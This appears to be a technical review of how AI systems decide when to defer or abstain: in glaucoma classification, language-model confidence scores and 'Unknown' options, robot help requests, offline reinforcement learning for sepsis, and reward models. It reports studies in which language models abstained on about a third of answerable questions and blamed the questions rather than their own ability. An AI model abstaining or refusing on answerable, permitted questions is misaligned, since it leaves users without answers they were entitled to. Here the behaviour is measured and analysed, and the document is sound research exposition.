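The two-stage model learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, which Wundram and Baumgartner call a shortcut. Some of this imbalance would be reasonable, because the version that deferred nothing classified only 44% of diseased eyes correctly, against 98% of healthy ones. But balanced accuracy fell as the model deferred more, which suggests that it also deferred diseased eyes it would have classified correctly.

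Accuracy rose with more deferral, as it should, when deferral was based on the classifier's own probability, SWAG or the Bayesian network. It fell with dropout, but the test covered only one version of dropout, with a rate of 0.2 at one point near the end of the network.

The deferral rate was also sensitive to the uncertainty threshold. Most scores were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the rate jump, even to 100%. For the Bayesian network, a usable threshold would have needed adjusting in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Developers can largely avoid this problem by setting the threshold by rank, since a computer sorts tiny numbers as easily as large ones. But a fixed threshold would remain fragile in use. If 90% of scores lie between 0 and 0.001, a drift of only 0.0001 can change 9% of the decisions.

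They then added five levels of blur and of noise to the test images. Blur did little harm. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved steadily with deferral, while the two-stage model got worse at every deferral rate. For the one-stage model, a change in α that should have increased deferral sometimes reduced it. On real photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, all seven methods failed as classifiers, with areas under the curve between 0.41 and 0.61, so the researchers did not test deferral there. The evidence that uncertainty scores work better on unfamiliar images therefore comes only from images with artificial blur or noise.

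The researchers point out that they used one dataset and only two trained methods. They also trained a new network for each value of α or β, so some of the erratic deferral rates may come from retraining rather than from the cost parameter. The test set contains only about 300 diseased eyes. If a model defers 90% of them, the accuracy on the remaining 30 has a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points.

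### What trained deferral can learn

The losses in the glaucoma study use a constant in place of the human's record, so neither trained model could learn what a specialist is good at. The main argument for training a model to defer is that it can learn this. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the human is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained alone to fit both groups fits neither. One trained together with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the human and fits the smaller one. No threshold on the first classifier's confidence can achieve this, because its line is in the wrong place.

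The example depends on the classifier being too simple for the whole task, and Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited. Without joint training, a developer can still exploit information that only the human has, such as a patient's history, by fitting a second model that predicts when the human is right and comparing its confidence with the classifier's. Mao and colleagues state that earlier work has shown joint training to be better than confidence-based deferral. The glaucoma results contradict this as a general claim, but they don't cover the setting where joint training should help most.

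Nor does trained deferral have to be worse on unfamiliar cases. Feng and colleagues trained a model to abstain at a cost δ, with a penalty λ on the share of all possible inputs that it accepts. The optimal model accepts a case when its expected loss is below

δ − λ / (density of training cases like it).

With δ = 0.3 and λ = 0.02, the limit is 0.28 where the density is 1 and 0.10 where it is 0.1. Below a density of about 0.07, the model always abstains. After training on the handwritten digits 0 to 8, it accepted 16% of pictures of clothing and 1% of random noise, while an ordinary network with a threshold on its uncertainty accepted 38% and 62%. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network on the unseen digit 9, accepting 28% against 24%. The protection depends on λ and on how the developer scales the inputs, because the scaling defines what counts as a possible case.

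Developers can also avoid retraining the model for each value of the cost parameter. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) trains one scorer with fixed hyperparameters, ranks the cases by score and defers as many as required. This makes the deferral rate exact on any batch, so the glaucoma models' large swings in deferral rate were partly due to how the researchers varied it. The hyperparameters can still change the ranking.

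A more recent result suggests that a learned rule can stay close to the ideal one across settings, though it tends to defer too much. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns during use when to pass a language model's queries to human experts, given how many are already waiting. Halfway through the test, the thresholds it had learned for a small model were within 0.09 of the ideal ones at every setting tried. Its decisions still differed from the ideal rule's because it made worst-case assumptions about scores for which it had few labels. On medical exam questions with two queries waiting, it deferred scores up to 30%, while the ideal rule accepted anything above 5%. The excess was larger for a more accurate model, which deferred less often and so produced fewer labels. On school mathematics problems, the system had collected only 2,649 labels for that model, compared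 with 9,901 for the weaker one, so it stayed cautious for longer.

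## Confidence and abstention in language models

An image classifier gives one probability for each possible answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many different texts can express the same answer. A developer who wants the system to defer doubtful questions must first turn this text into a single confidence score. Four such scores are common, and each has its own settings.

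### Four confidence scores

The first is token probability. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token. Developers therefore often normalise for length by taking the geometric mean, which Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, define for an answer of *n* tokens as

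confidence = exp((1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Normalising for length can reverse the order in which two answers rank by confidence. Suppose one answer has a single token with probability 0.80, and another has five tokens with probability 0.90 each. Multiplying the token probabilities gives scores of 0.80 and 0.59, so a system that defers the lower-scoring answer defers the longer one. The geometric mean gives 0.80 and 0.90, so the same system defers the shorter one.

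The last step, converting the average to a scale from 0 to 1, also affects which problems a fixed threshold keeps. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) tried four conversions on solutions to 300 school mathematics problems. All four ranked the problems identically, but their values fell in the ranges 0.475–0.500, 0.802–0.818, 0.906–1.000 and 0.990–1.000. A threshold of 0.90 would keep every problem with the last two conversions and none with the first two.

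Stated confidence is a number that the model writes next to its answer when prompted. It can be used even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

To measure agreement, the developer has the model answer the same question several times and takes the share of samples that match the most common answer. The samples differ because the model picks tokens at random. The temperature controls how much they differ by dividing the raw scores, as in temperature scaling, so a low temperature makes the model pick the most likely tokens more often. With few samples, agreement is a noisy score. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time and the system keeps a question when at least 70% of samples agree. With ten samples, two runs reach different decisions 21% of the time. With 40 samples, they do so about 8% of the time.

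Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples, but it first groups them by meaning. If *s*ⱼ is the share of samples in group *j*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *s*ⱼ log *s*ⱼ.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all sampled answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of samples, when they all differ in meaning. A second model usually judges whether two answers are equivalent by testing whether each implies the other.

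| Score | Settings that move it |
|---|---|
| Token probability | prompt wording, length normalisation, conversion to a 0–1 scale |
| Stated confidence | prompt wording, numerical scale, temperature |
| Agreement | prompt wording, temperature, number of samples, rule for matching answers |
| Semantic entropy | all the settings for agreement, plus the judging model and how strict it is |

Some versions of semantic entropy weight each group by the probability of its answers instead of counting them, which brings length normalisation back in.

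### Ten answers, grouped strictly or loosely

Suppose a patient asks an eye clinic's chatbot what to do about a sudden shower of dark spots in one eye. The system samples ten answers and passes the question to a nurse if their semantic entropy is above 1.0. Four answers are "See an eye doctor today", three are "Go to an emergency eye clinic today", two are "Have an eye doctor examine your retina today", and one is "Wait, because floaters are harmless".

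| How the judge groups the answers | Group sizes | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each must imply the other | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | defer |
| Same, but a retinal examination counts as seeing a doctor | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | answer |
| One must imply the other | 9, 1 | 0.33 | answer |

The strict judge separates the first two answers because seeing an eye doctor doesn't imply going to an emergency clinic. The loose judge groups them because going to an emergency clinic does imply seeing an eye doctor. The loose grouping hides a real disagreement if it matters to the clinic whether the patient goes to the emergency clinic or books an appointment, but the strict grouping wastes a nurse's time if any visit today will do. Neither judge would catch a mistake that all ten samples shared.

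The number of samples limits the score. Ten samples can give at most 2.30 and five at most 1.61, so a threshold of 1.7 would never defer anything after a developer halved the samples to save money. Temperature moves the score itself. If three meanings have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.61. It falls to 0.17 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.84 at 1.5. (This treats each meaning as a single choice. Real sampling applies the temperature to every token, so the effect is less predictable.)

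### Does stated confidence survive a change of wording or scale?

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of LLaMA-4 and two of Qwen3. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of questions.

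Such clusters make deferral decisions sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Raising it from 95 to 96 would change the decision on 42% of GPT-5.2's answers. A developer also could not defer exactly half of Gemini's answers using stated confidence alone, because more than half share the top value.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale that models used to report confidence. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to each model's ability at the task, with 1 as the ideal. Every model scored higher with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The gain stayed the same for the two models they retested at other temperatures. Scores were much lower with a scale from 60 to 100, at 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for the smaller Qwen3 model, because the models kept giving values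 near the top.

Part of that fall may come from the conversion. Dai and Wang converted every confidence score to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores above a cut-off of 0.90 or 0.95 as confident. A stated 95 becomes 0.95 on the usual scale but 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100, so it passes the 0.90 cut-off only on the usual scale. A deferral system with a threshold on rescaled confidence would have the same problem.

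Zong and colleagues found that stated confidence was more stable in GPT-4o mini, an older model. They asked it 14,267 factual questions, using four wordings of the prompt and then four ways of reporting confidence (0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100, and percentages). The model was wrong about 62% of the time throughout. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, stayed between 0.33 and 0.36, and the calibration error stayed near 0.4. They conclude that stated confidence is robust to both kinds of change.

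The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Zong and colleagues' measures mostly reflect the model's overall overconfidence, which is so large that a modest improvement in ranking would hardly affect them. Averages can also stay stable despite flips on individual questions, and the comparison does not count those flips. Some averages did change on multiple-choice questions. Across five wordings, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.35 on history questions, and the calibration error of the probability given to the chosen answer's letter ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 on law questions.

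### Adding the option "Unknown"

Instead of computing a score, a developer can let the model abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this option by itself in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. In the revised version of their study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each judged 1,000 statements as true or false from given facts. Every statement had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" to the permitted answers, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell by 19.8 percentage points.

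The word used for the abstention option had little effect. Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and some outputs described the random word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option to another position changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. Adding the option to four-option multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

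Temperature had little effect on the overall rate. Between 0 and 2.0, the largest rise was 7.4 points, for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on one of the two sets of statements. Individual decisions were less stable. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which a model had abstained and ran each one three more times with the same prompt. The model abstained all three times on 66% of them and reversed its decision at least once on the rest.

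To estimate how much of the abstention came from the prompt, the researchers removed the option and made the models answer the questions they had abstained on. They were right 66% of the time. If a model knows a share *a* of these answers and guesses the rest with a coin flip, then

0.66 = *a* + (1 − *a*)/2,

which gives *a* = 0.32. On this reasoning, the prompt caused about 32% of the abstentions, which leaves up to 68% for genuine uncertainty. The figure ranged from about 5% to 67% between combinations of model and dataset. A second estimate, from a program that read the conclusion out of each model's written reasoning, put the prompt's share at 41%. But when those texts reached a conclusion, it was the correct one only 52% of the time, which is no better than chance, so this adds little support.

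The 32% depends on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. If it had a 66% chance of being right on each question, a system with a threshold of 0.80 should defer them all. The results are consistent with that possibility too. With the option to abstain, the models answered about 65.5% of questions and got about 91% of those right, up from 79% when they had to answer everything. If each deferral counts as a fifth of an error, the total falls from 20.6 to 12.9 errors per 100 questions. Ling and colleagues report a fall in accuracy because they count every abstention as a failure, which makes sense for a test score but not for a system that passes deferred questions to a person.

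Their evidence still shows that an abstention rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. The models' explanations for abstaining don't help separate the two effects. At least 94.6% of the time, these explanations cited a problem with the question rather than the model's ability, although every question had an answer. Training can also affect abstention. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention in the two smaller models, but in the two larger models it raised accuracy with little change in abstention.

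### Abstention on medical questions

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, compared the effect of adding an option to abstain with that of removing details needed to reach the right answer, which ought to make a model less sure. They used multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a clinical question bank, and had GPT-4.1-mini remove the details. They measured uncertainty by the size of the answer set from conformal calibration. For most models, adding the option increased uncertainty far more than removing the details did, though GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

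It is worrying if a model reacts more to the list of options than to missing facts about the patient. Some of the effect may be mechanical, though, because an extra option is one more answer that can enter the set. Ling and colleagues found that their three models chose "Unknown" on at most 2.5% of the same licensing-exam questions. The models differ between the two studies, but the contrast suggests that an extra option can change an uncertainty score even when the model rarely chooses it. Adding the option would then affect a system that defers based on set size more than one that defers only when the model chooses that option.

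### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Zong and colleagues' I-CALM method uses the prompt to improve a model's choice between answering and abstaining. The researchers ask the model to state its confidence, tell it the points for each outcome (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and give it five principles, such as telling the truth. After each abstention, the model also gives its best guess, so they can check which of these questions it would have got wrong. They ran their main tests on a model they call GPT-5 mini, but their appendix gives it GPT-5.5's identifier.

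| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% |

Removing a few lines from the prompt can therefore lower the deferral rate from 44% to 24% or raise it to 75%. The effect of a simpler prompt, which merely permits models to say "I don't know", was even less predictable across models. Given this prompt, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

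The payoffs imply a threshold that a model could in principle work out. Answering has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*), so it beats the 0.4 for abstaining when *p* is above 0.70. If a wrong answer loses 100 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.994, and the model should hardly ever answer. But the hundredfold penalty changed almost nothing. GPT-5 mini still answered about 90% of the questions it would have got right, and its error rate on answered questions went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 made it more cautious, but it still answered many questions, even though no answer could earn more than 1 point. The numbers in such a prompt make the model more or less likely to abstain, but they don't set a threshold as the costs in Chow's rule do.

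Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a plain threshold on stated confidence that kept answers to the same share of questions. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on average, but most of that came from a 78% gain on Llama-3-8B. The plain threshold scored higher on GPT-5 mini.

### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

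Zhao's study tracks a model's uncertainty as it reasons in steps. After each step, the system samples five ways of finishing the solution and computes the entropy of the five final answers. If the entropy never rises by more than a small tolerance from one step to the next, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it defers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 school mathematics problems, the system kept 74% of the answers. The model was right on 68.8% of those and 46.8% of the rest, a gap of 21.9 points.

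| Temperature | Deferred | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 16.6 |
| 0.7 | 26% | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | 28% | 14.4 |

The signal appeared at all four temperatures, but its size varied. That variation could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the main result alone runs from 9.5 to 34.3 points. Three other random seeds gave smaller gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the gap was 11.5 points and the model's overall accuracy was about 90% instead of 63%. That difference in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, so some setting probably changed between the runs. A change in formatting alone could explain it, since leaving out the markers this model expects around a question cut its accuracy from about 63% to 38%.

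Changing the number of samples had more effect on who was deferred than on how well the signal worked. With three, five and ten samples per step, the gap stayed between 21 and 23 points, but the deferred share rose from 16% to 26% and then 30%. At least 32 of the 300 decisions therefore changed between three samples and five. More samples reveal more small rises in entropy, because three samples can produce only three different entropy values.

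Another of Zhao's robustness checks is weaker evidence than it appears. The result was identical for every tolerance up to 0.10, but entropy computed from five samples can take only seven values, and the closest two are 0.105 apart. In most cases, therefore, no tolerance smaller than that gap could have changed a decision.

Ranking problems by ordinary agreement among three complete solutions also worked slightly better than using the new signal. When the system kept the same share of problems, agreement gave 70.6% accuracy using about 830 tokens per problem, while the new signal gave 68.8% using about 1,500.

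### Cascades and thresholds on new data

A cascade sends each query to a small, cheap model first and passes it on to a larger one if the small model's score is poor. The recipient here is another model, so its chance of being right also varies from query to query. If *k* is the extra cost of the larger model, measured in errors, passing a query on is worthwhile when

*p*(large model right) − *p*(small model right) > *k*.

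With *k* = 0.05, a query that the large model has a 0.90 chance of answering correctly and the small model a 0.60 chance should go to the large model. An obscure question on which their chances are 0.33 and 0.30 should stay with the small model, even though its confidence is much lower than on the first query. A threshold on the small model's confidence alone that defers the first query will also defer the second, and the best threshold changes whenever the developer replaces either model.

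In Zhao's results, the same rule that kept 68% of the school problems kept only 27% of MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Deferring more of the harder problems is sensible, but the error rate on the ones it kept was still 36%, against 7% on the school problems. If a cascade used this rule, with a cost of 1 per query for the small model and 10 for the large one, its average cost per query would rise from 4.2 on the school problems to 8.3 on MATH-500. A developer who had promised an error rate below 10% on the small model's answers would break that promise on MATH-500 without having changed any setting.

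The rule did not carry over to another model either. On the same kind of school problems, Mistral-7B-Instruct kept 40%, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the signal separated Mistral's right and wrong answers at least as well.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that plans with a language model can use the same scores to decide when to ask a person. The model lists possible next actions as lettered options and assigns a probability to each letter. The program keeps every action whose probability is above a cut-off, which the developer can set by conformal calibration. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks for help if several do.

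Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and some other action 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.30, two actions remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. With a cut-off of 0.40, it takes the plastic one. If the cut-off stays at 0.30 but the temperature is lowered to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, so the robot again takes the plastic bowl without asking.

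Adding an option can also make the robot ask less often. If the developer adds "none of these" and it takes a fifth of the probability, the plastic bowl falls to 0.44 and the metal one to 0.28. Only the plastic bowl is now above the 0.30 cut-off, so the robot acts without asking, even though the model gives every action a lower probability than before. The developer would have to recalibrate the cut-off after changing the list.

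Long tasks make the cut-off harder to choose. If the robot keeps the right action in its set 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it keeps the right action at every step of a ten-step task only 35% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it must keep the right action about 99% of the time at each step. That requires a lower cut-off, which leaves more actions in each set, so the robot interrupts people more often.

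## Value estimates in reinforcement learning and reward models

The kitchen robot compared actions by their probabilities. A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which good outcomes earn rewards, compares them by value. The value of an action is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy, the rule that picks its actions. Later rewards usually count for less:

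value = average of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …),

where *r*₀ is the reward for the next step, *r*₁ the reward for the one after, and γ a number slightly below 1. Nobody knows the true value in advance, so the system has to estimate it. Given the mean and spread of an ensemble's estimates, it can choose cautiously by taking the action with the highest score, where

score = mean − *k* × spread.

The penalty weight *k* is a hyperparameter. The larger it is, the more the system avoids actions whose value it can't estimate well.

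### A new dose or the usual one

Suppose an intensive-care system can either recommend a new dose of a drug or leave the patient on the doctor's usual dose, which amounts to deferring to the doctor. The new dose has an estimated value of 10 with a spread of 3. The usual dose has a value of 7 with a spread of only 0.5, because many past patients received it. The scores are equal when

10 − 3*k* = 7 − 0.5*k*,

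which gives *k* = 1.2. Below that the system recommends the new dose, and above it the system defers.

If a change in an estimator setting doubles both spreads, as raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 does in the simplest network, the switch comes at *k* = 0.6. A system with *k* set to 1 would then start deferring such patients, although the data and the mean estimates are the same. If the penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, the switch comes at 0.34 before the doubling and 0.09 after it. A value of *k* copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the estimator is copied too.

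If the estimates are treated as a normal distribution, *k* determines how often the true value exceeds the calculated one. This happens 84% of the time with a weight of 1 and 90% of the time with a weight of 1.28. The developer who uses 1 would recommend the new dose, and the one who uses 1.28 would defer. But these percentages hold only if the spread of the estimates matches their real errors.

### Why near-ties make the action fragile

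Actions often have nearly equal values, because each one affects a single step and later actions can make up for much of the difference. Suppose the two best doses have true values of 8.02 and 8.00, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates rank the two doses in the wrong order 44% of the time. If 25 doses all have the same value, two networks with independent errors will pick the same dose for only one patient in 25, even though their policies have the same average value.

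Such flips are harmless if the values are equal, but the estimate includes only what the reward counts, and two doses that are equal by that measure may have different side effects. The highest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too high. With 25 equal doses and the same errors, it is too high by 0.2 on average. If the system's estimate for the usual treatment is almost exact, some alternative will nearly always look better, so without a penalty the system will almost never defer.

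### Treatment for sepsis

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how far a network's recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on choices made in building the network. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right doses. The network chose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The researchers used records from 7,956 patients, covering up to 72 hours in intensive care.

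Their baseline divided time into one-hour steps and summarised each patient's history, including past treatment, with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The reward was the fall in the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. They then varied these choices and the random seed.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Past treatment left out | a vasopressor at every time point |
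| Four-hour steps | nonzero vasopressor doses 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on long-term outcomes | high fluid doses more often, larger differences between seeds |
| GRU, a similar recurrent network, instead of the LSTM | fluid more often |
| New seed | different vasopressor doses, similar fluid doses |

The effect of step length also depended on the type of network. With the GRU, four-hour steps mainly increased the use of fluid rather than vasopressors and more than doubled the use of the maximum fluid dose.

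Policies from different seeds had similar estimated values but recommended different treatments, which is what near-ties would produce. However, the researchers warn that estimating a policy's value from old records can be biased and imprecise, so the policies may differ in real value even though their estimates are similar.

One row of the table, on whether the network has a record of past treatment, reflects a mistake rather than an arbitrary choice. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment are less likely to receive further doses and more likely to do badly, so a network without that record will overstate the benefit of giving more. All three earlier sepsis networks that the researchers discuss left the record out. The choice between LSTM and GRU is more troubling, because no medical or statistical argument favours either.

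Lu, Shahn and colleagues compared how often each policy recommended each treatment in total, across patients and time points. Like a deferral rate, these totals can understate how many individual decisions change, because opposite changes cancel out.

The networks also departed from medical practice in ways that look unsafe. For patients with mild organ failure, they recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave. The researchers suspect that the networks were extrapolating to treatments seldom seen in the records. The networks lacked the penalty on the spread that is meant to prevent this. The researchers suggest keeping only recommendations that many settings produce, and having experts check those.

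Four-hour steps remained the convention. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared several step sizes after converting the actions to a common form. The best size depended on how the policy was trained. Overall, steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results when combined with a fixed model of what doctors had done.

### Caution inside a learned model

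The sepsis networks were trained by offline reinforcement learning, meaning they learned from a fixed set of records without trying any treatments. In the model-based version, a developer first trains an ensemble to predict the next state and reward, then trains the policy on imagined sequences of steps called rollouts. The policy can collect high imagined rewards where the predictions are wrong, so developers subtract *k* times the ensemble's uncertainty from each imagined reward. The choice of *k* affects the whole policy, including how it acts where the predictions are good.

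*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined four settings of this method on simulated robots: the penalty type, the number of models, the penalty weight and the rollout length.

Researchers compared how well six penalties ranked predictions by their true error. On imagined runs in which the policy had exploited the model, the ensemble's standard deviation had a rank correlation with the error of 0.61 for a running robot and 0.79 for a hopping one. Two other penalties did much worse. One of these, which compares a random member's prediction with the rest of the ensemble's, had correlations of −0.02 and 0.22.

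The number of models affects some penalties more than others. One popular penalty is the largest gap between any two models' predictions. If the predictions of a single quantity follow a normal distribution, going from five models to ten raises the average largest gap by 32%, but the average standard deviation by only about 10%. Adding models therefore makes the system more cautious even if *k* stays the same, especially when the penalty is the largest gap. The experiments showed the same pattern, with the standard deviation and variance changing least. No single number of models ranked errors best in every case.

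An automatic search then tuned all four settings for each of twelve datasets. The starting point was MOPO, a well-known method whose developers had tried only the values 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight and the rollout length. The search chose weights from 0.2 to 39, rollouts of 5 to 47 steps, and 6 to 13 models. The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 on one dataset for the hopping robot, but fell from 32.7 to 31.7 on one for the running robot.

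The shape of the penalty mattered as well as how it ranked uncertainties. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so both rank uncertainties in the same order. Yet variance never performed well as a penalty on the hopping robot, while it brought significant gains on the running robot. Squaring gives large uncertainties more weight and small ones less, which changes the balance between reward and caution.

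Part of the gain from tuning may not carry over to new tasks, since the search picked settings separately for each dataset. But one shared recipe, with 20-step rollouts and automatic adjustment of the penalty weight, still averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO. Performance therefore does depend on these settings, and better defaults can recover some of the loss. A hospital has no comparable way to find the right *k* for a sepsis policy, because it can't score the policy by running it, as a developer can with a simulated robot.

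The penalties were also better at detecting wrong predictions than unfamiliar situations. In detecting the 10% most extreme cases, the standard deviation had an area under the curve of 0.90 for prediction error and 0.79 for distance from the recorded data. This helps the policy where the model predicts accurately outside its data, but it is less useful to a developer who wants the system to defer whenever a situation is new.

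Seeds can matter a great deal in this kind of learning too. Lu, Ball and colleagues trained simulated robots from images and penalised disagreement in the ensemble (*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, 2022). On one walking dataset, scores over six seeds averaged 43.9 with a standard deviation of 34.4. A method that used no learned model of the environment averaged 86.4 with a standard deviation of 5.6.

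### The edge of reach

All this assumes that the penalty works by keeping the policy away from wrong predictions. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption by replacing the learned model with the simulator's exact rules, which made the predictions perfect and reduced the penalties to zero. If the assumption were right, performance should have improved, but the score of a leading penalised method fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one dataset for a hopping robot and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one for a walking robot. The running robot was much less affected.

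Their explanation is that short rollouts leave some values untrained. Suppose a two-step rollout starts at a recorded state A and goes through B to C, and no rollout reaches C in fewer steps. Training sets the value of B to the reward for moving to C plus γ times the estimated value of C. But it never corrects the value of C, because no rollout continues from there. If C is worth 5 and the network estimates 50, nearly all of that error carries over to the value of B, and from there to the value of A. The policy picks actions with high estimated values, so it moves toward C, and more rollouts end there.

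To check this, the researchers built a small artificial environment with the same failure. Supplying the correct values at only these edge states, 0.4% of those sampled in training, solved the problem completely. On the standard robot tasks, the estimated values grew far beyond what the imagined rewards could explain, which also points to this cause.

The penalties had helped largely by accident, because uncertainty about the next state tends to be high far from the data, where edge states also lie. Improving the dynamics model reduces the spread of the ensemble's predictions, which also weakens the protection against errors at edge states. Unlike a perfect model, any real ensemble keeps some spread, but a penalty weight that was right for an earlier model may be too small for a better one.

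The proposed remedy, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. With perfect predictions, it scored 101.6 and 103.5 on the two datasets just mentioned. Adding networks tends to lower the estimate, as raising *k* does. For normally distributed estimates, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. In the dose example, where the decision switches at *k* = 1.2, using five networks would typically lead to choosing the new dose, and using ten would lead to deferring. The researchers also note that the benchmark's learned models are very accurate, and that a task with poorer predictions may need both kinds of protection.

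### Penalty weights in recent work

Developers still choose the penalty weight by trying several values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) tested six weights from 0.1 to 5.0 for MOPO and for a newer penalised method. This fiftyfold range includes weights that would lead to each of the two decisions in the dose example.

One reason no standard value has emerged may be that methods differ in what they penalise. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that ensemble variance can combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that earlier papers interpret the penalty as one, the other or both. The difference affects which patients are deferred. If a drug's effect varies widely between patients, a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty will count against the drug even when the records include thousands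 of people who took it.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, in a test on a four-legged robot, training without a penalty gave higher imagined rewards but took the policy into more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance. Developers therefore can't choose the penalty setting *k* by maximising imagined reward, because that would favour having no penalty.

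*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, found evidence of stability when it varied the settings of a method that learns first from recorded data and then by acting. The average score on four tasks stayed between 80.0 and 82.1 as a constant that compresses the uncertainty went from 0.5 to 2.5, and between 79.8 and 82.1 as the range of trade-offs between optimism and pessimism changed. The experiment changed one setting at a time, so it could not detect the kind of interaction found in the sepsis study.

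### Reward models with equal accuracy

Language-model developers use value estimates of another kind. A reward model scores whole answers after training on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual model assumes that

probability that people prefer answer 2 = 1/(1 + exp(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. A system can generate *n* answers and return the one with the highest score, which is best-of-*n* selection. Developers can also train the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. And a chatbot could pass a question to a person when its best answer scores poorly or several reward models disagree about it.

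In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much such scores depend on the seed. At each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights, they trained five language models from scratch with different seeds. For each task, they then turned each language model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries and 69.2% on helpful replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

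Two reward models built on different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, at every model size. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, but they also gave inflated scores to the answers the others scored highest. An ensemble made by repeating only the last stage of training will therefore underestimate uncertainty.

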